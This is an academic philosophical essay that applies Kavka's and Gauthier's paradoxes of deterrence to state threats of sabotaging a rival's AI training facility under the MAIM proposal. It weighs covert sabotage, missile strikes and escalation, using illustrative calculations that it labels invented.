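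Weak deterrence also makes a threat harder to justify morally. Kavka restricted his argument to cases with at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, and the risk was small because the threat was likely to succeed. A nuclear power can reasonably hope that it will never have to carry out its threat, but a state that threatens sabotage should expect that it might well have to. If the sabotage would be seriously wrong, the state therefore cannot excuse its intention by saying that it will probably never act on it.

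The third condition, in the 1978 version, requires both harms to be very great. The sabotage fails this condition too, but that helps the defender's case. Kavka included the condition to ensure that the balance of benefits and harms supported having the intention, and this is easier to show when the response does little damage.

The remaining condition is that the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to act if deterrence failed. Nation N meets it because retaliation comes too late to protect anything. In the case of the desert facility, the start of the recursion triggers the response, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect the harm to come months or years later. Sabotage in that interval may prevent the disaster, which gives the defender a reason to act that N does not have.

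The numbers show the difference as well. Once the rival has gone ahead, doing nothing costs H and acting costs S + (1 − r)H, so acting is the less harmful choice whenever

$$S < rH$$

In the example, S is 5 and rH is 80. For pure retaliation, rH is zero, and any harmful response does more harm than that. Sabotage could still be wrong for reasons other than expected harm, and the standards for justified preventive force require more than S being lower than rH. But if the sabotage meets those standards, the reasons against it are not conclusive, and the fourth condition fails.

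The failure of this condition is enough to block Kavka's derivation. He concludes, paradoxically, that it would be wrong to apply the sanction but right to form the intention to apply it. He derives the second claim from the other conditions and his assumption about utility, but the first follows directly from the fourth condition. Without that condition, nothing in the argument implies that the response is wrong, so the Wrongful Intentions Principle doesn't rule out intending it. This holds as long as the sabotage is permissible, even if it isn't a duty.

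Kenny, who holds firmly to the principle, would have to agree. He writes that it can be right to intend to imprison someone if a court convicts him, though it would be wrong to intend to imprison him whatever the verdict. The conditional intention is legitimate because imprisoning him would be legitimate after a conviction. By the same test, a government may intend to sabotage a facility if a recursion occurs, provided that sabotage would be legitimate in that case.

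Like the first, Kavka's other two paradoxes don't arise in the desert case. He observes that an intention formed on purpose is part of two actions, as the last step in forming the intention and the first step in carrying it out. In the nuclear case, a good leader has strong reasons to form the intention but conclusive reasons not to carry it out, so she can't form it without becoming either irrational or morally worse. In the desert case, the need to stop the recursion supports both actions, so she can make the threat sincerely without becoming morally worse.

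### Avoiding the paradox without solving it

Threats of sabotage do not solve the moral paradox of deterrence. A solution has to explain which of Kavka's three inconsistent claims is false, and considering the desert facility does not help us choose. Someone who couldn't decide between Kavka and Kenny about threats to burn cities will be just as undecided after considering threats against data centers.

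Kavka stated his paradox as the claim that *there are cases* in which it is right to form an intention that it would be wrong to fulfil. A single possible case makes this true, however many harmless cases there are. In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, Lewis made a similar point against people who recommended bluffing. He wrote that a paradoxical case is by definition one in which bluffing won't succeed, and that nobody gets rid of a paradox "by talking about an unparadoxical case instead." The desert facility is one of the unparadoxical cases he sets aside, because there is an independent reason to carry out the threat.

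A third claim, that the paradox now arises for fewer threats, would be true if governments replaced threats against cities with threats of sabotage. But Hendrycks and colleagues say explicitly that MAIM does not displace mutual assured destruction. It adds a second kind of vulnerability, so every earlier paradoxical threat remains. Under MAIM a smaller share of the world's deterrent threats might be paradoxical, but only because there would be more threats in total.

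### The same escape in the Cold War

Some defenders of nuclear deterrence had also looked for something permissible to threaten, so that the fourth condition would fail for nuclear weapons. Their best candidate was counterforce, which means striking an enemy's military forces while sparing its cities as far as possible.

The theologian Paul Ramsey gave this idea its boldest defense, relying on the doctrine of double effect. According to Political Theology's *The Nuclear Revolution and the Bellum Contra Bellum Justum*, Ramsey held that a state at war could in theory level a city and kill its inhabitants without doing wrong, provided it aimed only at a legitimate military target and the deaths were incidental to the attack.

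McMahan reports one test for whether such deaths are incidental. They are unintended if the attackers would have achieved their aims just as well had no civilians been nearby. By this test, an army that uses nuclear weapons on a battlefield may not intend to kill the villagers who live beside it. McMahan accepts that limited strikes on remote military bases might satisfy the rules of war. But he doubts that they could support a policy of deterrence, because in nearly every realistic case the credibility of a threat of limited use depends on the danger of escalation.

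Kenny shows how deadly even a limited attack would be by citing Operation Square Leg, a British government exercise in which no bombs fell on inner London and only five fell around its edge, at targets such as Heathrow airport. In that scenario, five million people in the London area died within two months. Kenny also argues that if Soviet leaders refrained from destroying Western cities after a limited Western strike, it would be because they feared an all-out attack on their own. The limited threat therefore depended on the threat of all-out attack, which its defenders had called immoral and claimed to do without.

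Grisez (1982) argues in *The Moral Implications of a Nuclear Deterrent* that the deaths threatened by a nuclear deterrent are not incidental, even if every American warhead is aimed at a military target. The policy's purpose is still to deter. It deters through the whole of the threatened harm, and the deaths of millions of innocent people are an essential part of that harm. He concludes that "targeting is not the issue" and that these deaths are part of what the nation chooses, even if they would be a side effect of the explosions.

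Grisez and Boyle later wrote a book on deterrence with the legal philosopher John Finnis. In it they respond to William Clark, the American national security adviser, who had assured the Catholic bishops that the United States did not target civilians "as such." The reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought they easily showed that this assurance was a sophistry.

Their objection is powerful, but it works only if the threat depends on the civilian deaths. A government can know that a rival fears some side effect, and even be glad of it, without relying on it. In his defense of nuclear deterrence, Lewis gave two reasons for thinking that a threat to attack only the enemy's unfired missiles would be frightening enough. The first was that the attack would destroy so much else, and relying on that is exactly what Grisez objects to. The second was that the enemy would be afraid to lose the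 missiles even if it stood to lose nothing else. If that is true, the threat would work even if the attack killed no civilians, and Grisez's objection doesn't apply.

Better weapons have made the disagreement easier to test, at least in principle. In *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), the political scientist Scott Sagan compares an old Polaris missile, which would have landed more than a mile from its target half the time, with a current American bomb that is far more accurate and has an adjustable yield. If threats to use the newer weapons deter as well as the old threats did, Lewis was right that an enemy's fear of losing its weapons is enough to deter it. If they deter less well, fear for civilians was part of the deterrent. American guidance since 2013 has required nuclear plans to distinguish military from civilian targets and to limit harm to civilians. Yet the dominant logic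 of nuclear deterrence has been the punishment of noncombatants, though strategists mostly describe it in more clinical language, according to an article published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. A military can follow the new rules in its plans while its rivals still fear for their cities.

The threat against the desert facility passes the test that counterforce threats had trouble passing. It would deter just as well if nobody could get hurt. The rival would lose its training run and the lead it hoped to gain even if it sent every employee home, so the defender would have no reason to object to an evacuation or to find a new target after one. Rehman and colleagues complained that a sabotaged rival loses only its project. That may be a fair criticism of the threat's strength, but it also means that the threat deters only through the loss of the project, not through fear for human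 lives.

Kenny's point about relying on a worse threat is harder to answer. Suppose that the rival discovers who ruined its training run and considers firing missiles at the defender's data centers or air bases. The defender's nuclear arsenal might deter it. In that case, the defender can risk threatening sabotage partly because it also threatens something worse. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on anyone knowing who carried out an attack, and a saboteur nobody can identify has less need of nuclear protection. But this defender has issued warnings, so the rival would have a good idea whom to blame.

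The best reply is that the two threats deter different acts. The prospect of losing the training run discourages the recursion, while the nuclear arsenal discourages attacks on the defender, as it did before anyone thought of training a superintelligence. If the nuclear threat is wrong, the defender ought to give it up, and then it might no longer dare to sabotage anything. That would be a serious practical problem for MAIM, but it would not show that the defender intends to hurt anyone when it threatens to disable the facility.

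A government disappointed with the results might want to threaten something more frightening. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that states could threaten assets unrelated to AI, and could do so long before a project goes online. We would then have to ask again whether the prospect of harm to civilians is what deters the rival, because the answer for the desert facility does not carry over to these threats.

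### Deterrers who are mistaken

So far we have assumed that the defender is right about the danger. But governments are often wrong about what happens in buildings in other countries, and Kavka deliberately left such mistakes out of his discussion. His Wrongful Intentions Principle forbids intending what one *knows* to be wrong, and a Special Deterrent Situation requires the defender's beliefs to be both reasonable and correct. In a footnote, Kavka assumes that whenever an act would be wrong, the person considering it knows this, because he wanted to avoid the separate problem of whether people ought to do what is actually right or what they believe to be right.

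That problem is unavoidable for threats of sabotage. Suppose a government studies the desert facility and wrongly concludes that a recursion is under way, when the rival is training an ordinary model under the direction of human researchers. Sabotage would wreck a legitimate project, perhaps start a conflict, and prevent nothing. But the government doesn't believe that it has conclusive reasons to hold back, so it is not in a Special Deterrent Situation. It also doesn't know that the sabotage would be wrong, so the Wrongful Intentions Principle does not apply. The government escapes the paradox because it is mistaken, but it still intends to do something wrong.

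Even if a government says it would sabotage a facility only if there was a recursion, it has to act on what it believes. Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM this way, writing that a state can expect sabotage "if any rival believes" that its project poses an unacceptable risk. In practice, then, the government intends to sabotage whatever it takes to be a recursion, and that will include some facilities where none is happening.

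A government that acts on its threat could sabotage many ordinary facilities by mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 out of 100 large facilities are running a recursion. The government's spies recognize nine recursions in ten and mistake one ordinary facility in ten for a recursion. They will correctly report 4 or 5 recursions and falsely report 9 or 10. If the government acted on every report, it would be wrong about two times in three, even though its spies judge nine facilities in ten correctly. If half of the facilities were running recursions, only one report in ten would be false. A threat that is safe to act on when recursions are common could therefore be reckless while they are rare.

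Some mistaken governments are more to blame than others. Lewis imagines someone who has locked the whole supply of an antitoxin in a safe during an epidemic and lost the combination. It may be right to find a safecracker, even if this takes a week. Dialing the correct combination at once would have better results, but nobody knows what it is. Lewis calls the search for a safecracker subjectively right, meaning that it is the best gamble given what the person believes. Such a gamble can still be wrong in a broader sense, he adds, if the beliefs behind it are irrational given the evidence.

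Suppose two governments intend to sabotage the same harmless facility. One checked its sources and looked for innocent explanations, but through bad luck still concluded that the facility was dangerous. The other saw satellite photographs of a very large cooling plant and assumed the same. Their intentions are the same, and neither faces Kavka's paradox. They differ in how they formed their beliefs, which happened before either intended anything. Judging them therefore requires examining the evidence they had and how they used it.

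Governments also have a motive to get this wrong. Kavka says that a good leader in a Special Deterrent Situation can form the necessary intention only by making herself a worse person, unless she can change the facts or her beliefs about them. He does not pursue that exception, and it is little use in the nuclear case, because it would be hard for anyone to believe that burning a city full of children was justified. It may be quite easy to believe that sabotaging an AI project is justified. A leader who wants a competitor's laboratory to fail only has to believe a little more than her intelligence reports support. She can then form the intention without giving up her values or troubling her conscience, so she never faces the paradox that might have made her hesitate.

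One remedy is to extend the Wrongful Intentions Principle so that it also forbids intending what one *ought* to know is wrong. McMahan's objection to risking wrongdoing already covers this case, because people can risk doing wrong without knowing that the act is wrong. A policy of sabotaging suspected recursions risks attacking people who aren't running one. The seriousness of this objection depends on how often the government would be wrong, how much damage it would do in those cases, and how much danger it would prevent when it was right.

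In Lewis's defense of nuclear retaliation, the president's uncertainty helps to excuse a counterattack that may turn out to be useless. But the president knows that someone has committed an enormous crime. A government that suspects a recursion may not know whether there is anything to respond to, and that uncertainty is a reason to hold back and find out more.

Rehman and colleagues warn that states might attack too early on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from racing toward superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They may be right about where the danger comes from, but a government that wrecks a harmless project on weak evidence has still done wrong.

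Hendrycks and colleagues make a more useful proposal for getting better evidence. They suggest that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that they don't have to rely on spying alone when deciding whether an attack is justified. AI systems might do some of the inspecting by examining code on site and reporting only whether the facility is complying, without revealing trade or military secrets. Until such methods work, a rival that turns inspectors away may be hiding a recursion or only protecting its secrets, and the defender can't tell which from the refusal alone.

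## Gauthier's paradox: whether it would be rational to carry out the threat

Suppose the defender knows from inspections that a recursion is under way at the desert facility. Sabotage might be morally permissible but still a mistake, because the rival could respond by starting a war. The defender may then find that the threat was worth making but is not worth carrying out. This is the rationality paradox, in which someone can benefit from forming an intention but would not benefit from acting on it.

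An act is "rational" here if it is the best available way for the agent to get what it wants, whatever one thinks of those wants. A burglar who waits until the family has gone on vacation is acting rationally in this sense.

Kavka thought the two paradoxes were closely parallel, but he describes a case in which only the moral one arises. Someone has to threaten to kill a whole group to deter one of its members. She doesn't care about the others, and she wants offenders to suffer. If the threat fails, killing the group would be wrong, but it would get her what she wants. Kavka suggests that some nuclear retaliation is like this, because a nation that has lost everything in a surprise attack and is indifferent to foreigners has no selfish reason to hold back. He observes that strategists seldom worried about whether that kind of retaliation would be rational. They worried about a limited attack,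 or an attack on an ally, after which striking back would endanger the cities the nation still had.

A government considering an attack on an AI facility is in this second position, because its cities are intact and it could lose them by attacking.

### When the intention pays and the act does not

Vorobej (1986), in *Gauthier on Deterrence*, sets out the preferences that create the paradox. Nation B would like to attack nation A if it could do so without suffering retaliation. A most wants not to be attacked. But if B does attack, A would rather not retaliate, because retaliation would add to the devastation and leave A worse off. If B knows this and knows that A is rational, it has no reason to believe A's threat to retaliate.

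Some numbers show why A would still like to be able to make the threat sincerely. Say that A values peace at 1, an attack without retaliation at *u*, and an attack followed by retaliation at 0, where *u* lies between 0 and 1. As in the earlier calculations, *p* is the chance of an attack if A lacks the intention to retaliate, and *q* is the chance if A has it. Without the intention, A can expect (1 − *p*) + *pu*. With it, A can expect 1 − *q*, because an attack would now lead to retaliation, which A values at nothing. The intention pays when

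$$q < p(1-u)$$

This is the same condition that determines whether Kavka's nation N would lower the expected harm by intending to retaliate, with outcomes rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The calculation for N included harm to everyone, whereas this one includes only what A cares about.

Let *u* be 0.4, and suppose that the intention cuts the chance of an attack from 0.5 to 0.1. A's expected utility is then 0.9 with the intention and 0.7 without it. With these values, forming the intention is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of an attack to below 0.3.

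Suppose that the attack comes anyway. A gets 0 if it retaliates and 0.4 if it holds back, so it does better by holding back. A's wants have not changed, and it always knew that there was one chance in ten of this happening. It could therefore have worked out beforehand that it would hold back. But a nation that is sure it will hold back can't sincerely intend to retaliate, so it seems that A must settle for 0.7 when a more hot-headed nation could have had 0.9.

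### Gauthier's first answer

In a 1984 paper, *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality*, Gauthier argued that it would be rational for A to retaliate, though he did not deny that retaliation would do A more harm than good. He thought that an intention and the act that fulfils it must be rational or irrational together, and forming the intention is clearly rational when it raises A's prospects from 0.7 to 0.9. On the resulting theory, as Parfit (2001) summarizes it, we should try to benefit ourselves through our dispositions, and an act is rational if it results from a disposition that it was best for us to have.

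MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs the argument as follows. A rational agent takes the most beneficial option, which here is to intend to retaliate. Nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational, so retaliation must be rational. MacIntosh admits that this sounds like a bad argument, because it seems to amount to inferring that something is true because it would be useful if it were. For example, it would be useful to A if missiles bounced off its cities, but that doesn't mean they do.

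His best defense of Gauthier is that rationality, unlike truth, may depend entirely on what serves the agent's wants. An agent who chooses the most beneficial policy and sticks to it can expect to do better than one who recalculates at every step. If rationality is about getting what one wants, it is odd to call only the recalculating agent rational, since that agent can expect to get less.

Lewis denied that an act must be rational if it is rational to intend it. He thought it could be rational to commit oneself to irrational behavior. Gauthier called this inconsistent because nobody can accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, Lewis answers "Why not?", since here too his two judgments are about different acts, making the commitment and carrying it out.

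Lewis also offers a better argument for Gauthier's side than the charge of inconsistency. People don't acquire an intention just by saying "I shall." They have to give themselves something that will move them to act when the time comes, and that would be a desire. Retaliating would then satisfy a desire that A really has, so it would be rational. Lewis replies that it would be rational only in a minimal sense, because the implanted desire doesn't fit with A's other desires and acting on it doesn't serve A's desires as a whole. Someone who had himself hypnotized into craving chalk would satisfy a desire by eating some, but we would hardly call that sensible.

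### Reconsidering after the attack

Vorobej's objection is more damaging because it uses Gauthier's own standard. According to MacIntosh, Vorobej grants that an act is rational if it comes from the most beneficial disposition, but argues that the most beneficial disposition changes once the attack has happened. Before the attack, A did better with a disposition to retaliate. Afterward, that disposition gets A nothing, while a disposition to hold back gets it 0.4. A should therefore drop the old disposition and hold back. Gauthier holds that an intention is rational if and only if acting on it is, so if retaliation is irrational, the intention to retaliate was irrational from the start.

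Gauthier could say that A already took the possibility of failure into account when it adopted its policy, so reconsidering now would count the same harm twice. MacIntosh answers that A's situation has changed. When A adopted the policy, it had a chance of deterring the attack and a risk of having to retaliate. Now it can't deter anything, and the harm of retaliating is certain. This seems right, because having foreseen that deterrence might fail doesn't give A a reason to retaliate once it has failed.

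MacIntosh still thinks that A can rationally retaliate, but only if it first changes what it wants. If A wants only to minimize the harm to everyone, the best way to do that may be to start wanting something else as well, such as to see aggressors punished. A's threat would then be credible, because A would want to retaliate even when retaliation does no good. Retaliating would serve A's new preferences, so this would not require a new theory of rational action. Kavka's good leader does something similar when she has herself reeducated.

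Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, separates the question of whether forming the intention is rational from the question of whether the person who forms it can be fully rational, given that she knows the intended act is not. Kavka answered yes to the first and no to the second, so his successful deterrer must suffer from some kind of blindness. Kroon argues that a fully rational person could form the intention while knowing that the act would be irrational. He thinks the early nuclear strategists believed this about themselves and would have found little comfort in Kavka's version.

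But Kroon does not accept Gauthier's argument for this conclusion. He reads Gauthier as relying on the idea that an agent who has not changed cannot become irrational by carrying out her own rational plan. Kroon replies that the agent's integrity also counts against forming the plan. If she rejects useless destruction everywhere else in her life, it is hard to see how she can resolve to commit some and keep her integrity. His own position leaves the practical question of why a rival should fear a threat from someone who will still be rational after it fails.

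Brams and Kilgour, who study deterrence with game theory, think Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if some earlier commitment, and not just an intention, ensures that the retaliator will carry out its threats. The figure of 0.9 also depends on such a commitment, because it assumes that A's intention persuades the rival. If the rival expects A to reconsider after an attack, *q* may be no lower than *p*, in which case the intention gains A nothing.

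### Why Gauthier changed his mind about threats

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdraws the defense of deterrence he gave ten years earlier in his first paper on the subject. He still holds that it can be rational to keep a commitment when breaking it would be better for the agent, but now only if she expects to be better off, even after keeping it, than if she had never made it.

Gauthier explains the test with an example of two farmers. Your crops will be ready next week and your neighbor's a week later. He will help you only if he believes you will help him in return, and he is too shrewd to be fooled. You are selling your farm and retiring to Florida after the harvest, so your reputation doesn't matter to you. Once he has helped you, helping him takes work and gains you nothing. Gauthier thinks you should help him anyway. Sharing the work of both harvests is better for you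 than harvesting alone, which you would have had to do if you had been unable to sincerely assure him of your help.

Gauthier gives the same answer to Kavka's toxin puzzle. Someone will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin in the morning that will make you miserable for a day. You don't have to drink it to keep the money. Kavka thought that by morning you would have no reason to drink it, so you could not rationally intend to the night before. Gauthier says that you should drink it, because a day's illness and a million dollars are better than neither. Philosophers still disagree. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, argues that even if it is rational to intend to drink the toxin, it doesn't follow that it is rational to drink it.

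Threats usually fail Gauthier's test. In another of his farming stories, two neighbors share the upkeep of a lane, and the one who lives farther along it proposes to stop contributing. The other threatens to let the whole lane go to ruin. If the threat fails and she carries it out, she is worse off than if she had never made it, because she has no usable lane instead of one she maintains by herself. Likewise, A gets 0 by retaliating, but would have had 0.4 after an attack if it had never threatened anyone.

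On Gauthier's 1984 view, she should carry out the threat if making it was a good gamble at the time and the outcome was one she had known was possible. He now thinks this ignores something she has learned since. She may have thought the threat would probably fail, but she believed that making it was her best course of action, and she now knows it was not. The farmer whose neighbor has helped with the harvest has no such reason to revise his view of his assurance, because it got him the help he wanted.

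MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, points out that people who want above all to avoid harm may, oddly, be unable to deter it because of that aversion. Gauthier concedes something similar, that a rational person might be unable to make a sincere threat that could save her from serious misfortune.

He makes an exception for policies. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. Retaliating in a particular case may lose money, even counting the effect on the firm's reputation, but the firm may still be better off than if it had never had the policy. Suppose each successful threat gains it 2 units and carrying out a failed one costs it 5. After nine successes and one failure, the firm is 13 units ahead, so it can be rational to carry out the failed threat.

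The exception does not cover what Gauthier calls an "apocalyptic threat", a limit that matters a great deal for nuclear weapons. Such a threat would require the threatener to bring utter disaster on herself if it failed, and no run of earlier successes could make up for that. Gauthier concludes that a rational agent can't knowingly and sincerely make one, however unlikely it is to fail.

### Covert sabotage and open strikes

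Gauthier counts something as a threat only if the threatener would lose by carrying it out. A farmer who tells his neighbor that he won't help with the harvest unless he gets help in return is not making a threat in this sense, because he loses nothing by refusing. Similarly, a state that threatens to sabotage a rival's project, and would gain by doing so, is still making an interdiction threat but doesn't face Gauthier's problem, because we need no special theory of rationality to explain why it would follow through.

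Whether a state would gain depends on the method. Suppose that the defender values a world in which the rival never starts a recursion at 1. If the recursion starts and the defender halts it, the outcome is worth 0.8, because the rival is angry and may try again. If the recursion continues, the outcome is worth 0.3, and if there is a war it is worth 0. Let *w* be the chance that the defender's response leads to war, and let *r* be the chance that it halts the project if there is no war. The response is then worth

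$$(1-w)\,[\,0.8r + 0.3(1-r)\,]$$

Suppose that covert sabotage has a 5 percent risk of war and, if war does not follow, halts the project 60 percent of the time. An open missile strike halts it 90 percent of the time if war does not follow, but the risk of war is 70 percent. These figures are invented.

| Response once the recursion has started | Risk of war | Chance of halting the project if there is no war | Worth to the defender |
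|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | none | none | 0.3 |
| Covert sabotage | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Open strike | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.225 |

Covert sabotage is worth nearly twice as much to the defender as doing nothing. If the rival goes ahead, carrying out the threat is therefore the defender's best option, so there is no rationality paradox. Lewis set aside cases of deterrence for the same reason when retaliation would "serve some genuine end."

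The paradox returns with the open strike. The threat may well be worth making. Suppose the rival has an even chance of going ahead without it, and a sincere threat would cut this to one in ten. The defender's expected value is then about 0.92 if it intends to strike should the rival go ahead, and 0.65 if it resolves to do nothing. But once the rival has started the recursion, doing nothing is worth 0.3 and striking only 0.225, even though a strike would probably stop the project.

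The strike is worth 0.75 if there is no war, so it breaks even when 0.75(1 − *w*) equals 0.3, that is, when the risk of war is 60 percent. Better missiles would help little, because most of the danger lies in the rival's response. Even if the strike were certain to halt the project, the break-even risk would rise only to 62.5 percent. The break-even risk for covert sabotage is 50 percent, so sabotage can also be irrational if the rival is likely to discover it and treat it as an act of war.

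The answer is more sensitive to how bad the defender thinks letting the project continue would be. If that outcome is worth 0.1 instead of 0.3, the same strike is worth about 0.22, more than twice the value of doing nothing, and the break-even risk of war rises to about 86 percent. A government that thought a rival's superintelligence was as bad as a nuclear war would find almost any strike rational, but it would escape the paradox only because it believed war would leave it no worse off.

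Nobody knows the true figures, just as nobody knew them for nuclear deterrence, and no government should launch missiles over a difference as small as that between 0.31 and 0.3. But the calculation does show how two officials who agree about the missiles and the facility might still disagree about a strike, because they differ on whether the rival would fight over the facility.

### Threatening a nuclear-armed rival

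The rival can make the same calculation. If it thinks the defender puts the risk of war above 60 percent, it will expect the defender to back down, and the threat will have little effect. The rival therefore has a motive to make war look likely. It might announce that it will treat a missile attack on a data center like one on its capital.

The defender has reason to doubt that announcement, just as the rival has reason to doubt the defender's original threat. If the defender destroys the data center, the rival will have lost some expensive chips and perhaps its lead in AI. It can then accept this loss or start a war in which it may lose everything. If it is rational, it will probably accept the loss, and the defender may foresee this and strike after all.

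This does not make the risk of war small. Governments can't be very confident about each other's preferences, and missiles headed for a data center may look on radar like the start of a much larger attack. Officers may also have orders that nobody has time to withdraw. The defender has to take the risk seriously even if it is sure that no rational leader would choose war, and the rival has to consider that the defender may misjudge the risk.

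Lewis lists several ways to make a threat believable without relying on a sincere and irrational intention. A government can stake its reputation, make the response automatic, encourage the fear that it will lose its temper, or leave everyone uncertain about what it will do. Reputation is the most ordinary of these. Suppose the defender's president promises on television to destroy any facility where a recursion is under way. If the president then did nothing, allies would stop trusting the country's other promises, and doing nothing might be worth only 0.2. Striking would still be worth 0.225, because the government keeps its word even if the strike fails, so striking would now be the better choice.

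The government has made the strike rational by making it worse not to strike. The chance of war after a strike is still 70 percent. If the threat works, the broadcast will have prevented a disaster with little sacrifice, but if it fails, the broadcast will have given the president a new motive to order a strike that will probably start a war.

An automatic response would satisfy Brams and Kilgour, because nobody could reconsider after deterrence failed. It would also remove the chance to notice a mistake. Dworkin makes this point about an imaginary machine that launches missiles at anyone who attacks with nuclear weapons. The machine reduces the risk of retaliation by making an attack less likely, but it also adds to that risk because nobody can change their mind once an attack occurs. For an AI facility, the machine would also have to distinguish a recursion from ordinary research.

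Gauthier's two theories have opposite implications for the strike. Under his 1984 theory, forming the intention to strike is rational because it raises the defender's prospects from 0.65 to 0.92, and carrying it out is therefore rational too. Under his 1994 theory, the defender should not strike, because striking leaves it worse off than if it had never threatened anything. If it sees this in advance, it can't sincerely threaten to strike. A broader policy of threats would not change this result. A strike that will probably lead to nuclear war is close to what Gauthier had in mind when he wrote about apocalyptic threats, and having deterred a few earlier projects would do little to make up for it.

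The policy exception may be useful for lesser forms of sabotage. Suppose a state can ruin a minor project only by using a rare flaw in the rival's software, which the rival will then find and repair. The flaw may be worth more to the state than stopping that project. But on Gauthier's later view, using up the flaw can still be rational if the state's policy has already discouraged several larger projects, because the state remains better off than it would have been without the policy.

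### When a justified strike would be irrational

A state that has escaped the moral paradox may therefore still face the rationality paradox. A strike that would stop a dangerous project and do little harm to anyone outside the facility may even be morally right but irrational for the government that would have to order it.

This can seem strange, because the risk of war also counts morally. A 70 percent chance that a strike will lead to a war that kills millions of people is a reason to think the strike wrong. Lewis argues that the two paradoxes merge when an agent's ends are morally good and urgent enough that it would be wrong to pursue them irrationally. A government that cared equally about everyone would have no separate interests, so if the strike did not serve its ends, that would be because the strike was bad for people in general.

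The two questions can have different answers because real governments care more about their own citizens. Suppose the war would harm almost only the defender and would also stop the rival's project. The war is still worth 0 to the defender, but it might be worth 0.5 to the world as a whole, which would escape the danger from the project. The open strike is then worth 0.575 to the world, well above the 0.3 for doing nothing, but still only 0.225 to the defender. Other countries might have good reason to hope that the defender would strike, while its own leaders would have good reason to refuse.

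Conversely, a government might be able to destroy the facility with hardly any risk to itself and not care about the engineers inside or the town downwind. Like Kavka's vengeful threatener, it would have no trouble carrying out its threat. The rival would have good reason to take the threat seriously, even though the attack might be gravely wrong.

A rival deciding whether to go ahead will want to know what the defender will do. A legal or philosophical argument that a strike would be justified might reassure the officers who have to carry it out, but it would not protect the defender's cities from retaliation, and the rival knows this.

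## Threats against AI facilities to which the paradox still applies

The threat against the desert facility escapes the moral paradox because the defender would have good reason to carry it out. Other threats against the same building would not escape it as easily. The defender might threaten more harm than stopping the project could justify, act too late to stop anything, or threaten the building in reprisal for something unrelated to AI. Carrying out such a threat could be wrong, and if intending to do so would still prevent something terrible, Kavka's paradox still applies.

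### Threats that add punishment

A government that relies on sabotage may want to threaten something worse, because sabotage alone may not frighten its rival much. Within days of the MAIM proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a rival loses little more if it is sabotaged than if it halts.

David Abecassis doubts that the rival would even lose its program. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) says that developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering and restore the last good copy. Attacks on hardware also have limits. He writes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises he describes, teams playing the United States and China often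 sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both projects slowed down, but he had yet to see one stop. He admits that the sample is small.

A rough calculation shows why these doubts create pressure to add punishment. Suppose that the rival gains G if it completes the project and wastes C if the defender stops it. Let r again be the chance that sabotage stops the project, and let K be the cost to the rival of any punishment the defender adds. Going ahead is then worse for the rival than halting when

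$$(1-r)\,G < rC + K$$

If G is 100 and C is 5, sabotage that works 96 percent of the time is just enough to deter the rival without any punishment. If it works 80 percent of the time, the defender has to add a punishment that inflicts a loss of more than 16 on the rival, and if it works half the time, more than 47.5. The less able a defender is to stop the project, the more punishment it has to threaten. A rival that sees superintelligence as its only path to safety will also put G far higher than 100. But Abecassis notes that leaders often dislike gambling, and a high chance of losing an enormous investment might deter them even if the odds favored going ahead.

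Abecassis concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on attacks on assets unrelated to AI, or on general hostilities, which he considers much more dangerous than a threat to stop the project. He thinks the plan to use threats of sabotage to obtain inspections adds to the pressure to threaten other targets. A defender needs the threat of sabotage to get its inspectors in, but that threat isn't credible if the defender can't see whether a rival has crossed the red line. It might therefore threaten something it can already see, such as a port or a power station.

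Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a weak deterrent would make the rival's research slower and less risky. They want states to escalate in steps, each showing discomfort with the project and a readiness to go further. They doubt that any state would continue regardless of the consequences if it expected such a robust response.

Weak deterrence does not by itself require punishment, since sabotage can still do good after the threat of it has failed. But whether a readiness to escalate is innocent depends on the steps that would follow. If the final step is an attack on the rival's cities, the milder steps may deter partly because the rival fears that attack, and Kenny's objection to limited nuclear strikes applies here too.

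Some of the possible steps are very bad. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists what China might do to hold back an American superintelligence project. The list starts with cyberattacks and covert damage to data centers, then moves to frequent assassinations of leading researchers, missile strikes, and nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure. The last item is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across much of the continental United States. Delaney thinks the worst of these are far less likely than the mildest, and he isn't recommending them.

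A threat can be excessive without adding any punishment. Threatening an electromagnetic pulse would be an interdiction threat, because the pulse might set American AI back by years, but it would also cut off power to hospitals and water pumps in thousands of towns with no connection to AI. Mazarr later argued, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that the basic threat behind MAIM is not credible because neither country can carry it out without nuclear weapons. If he is right, governments that want to stop a determined rival may have to choose between a threat that is too weak and one that would be monstrous to carry out.

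One way to recognize added punishment is to imagine that the rival's training run fails on its own just before the defender responds. Corrupting the model or cutting the facility's power line would then be pointless. Blacking out the rival's capital would serve the same purpose as before, so it was never a way to stop the project. The test doesn't identify the electromagnetic pulse as a problem, because the pulse would also be pointless if the run had failed. For harm that would stop the project, one has to ask whether something milder would have worked and, if not, whether the harm is still excessive.

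The blackout would be wrong if the power stations contributed nothing to the project and the people who lost heat and medical care had no part in it. The defender might still have good reason to intend it, since the intention might be what finally deters the rival. The moral paradox therefore still applies, but only to this part of the threat. Someone who accepts the Wrongful Intentions Principle could allow the defender to intend to corrupt the model but not to intend the blackout.

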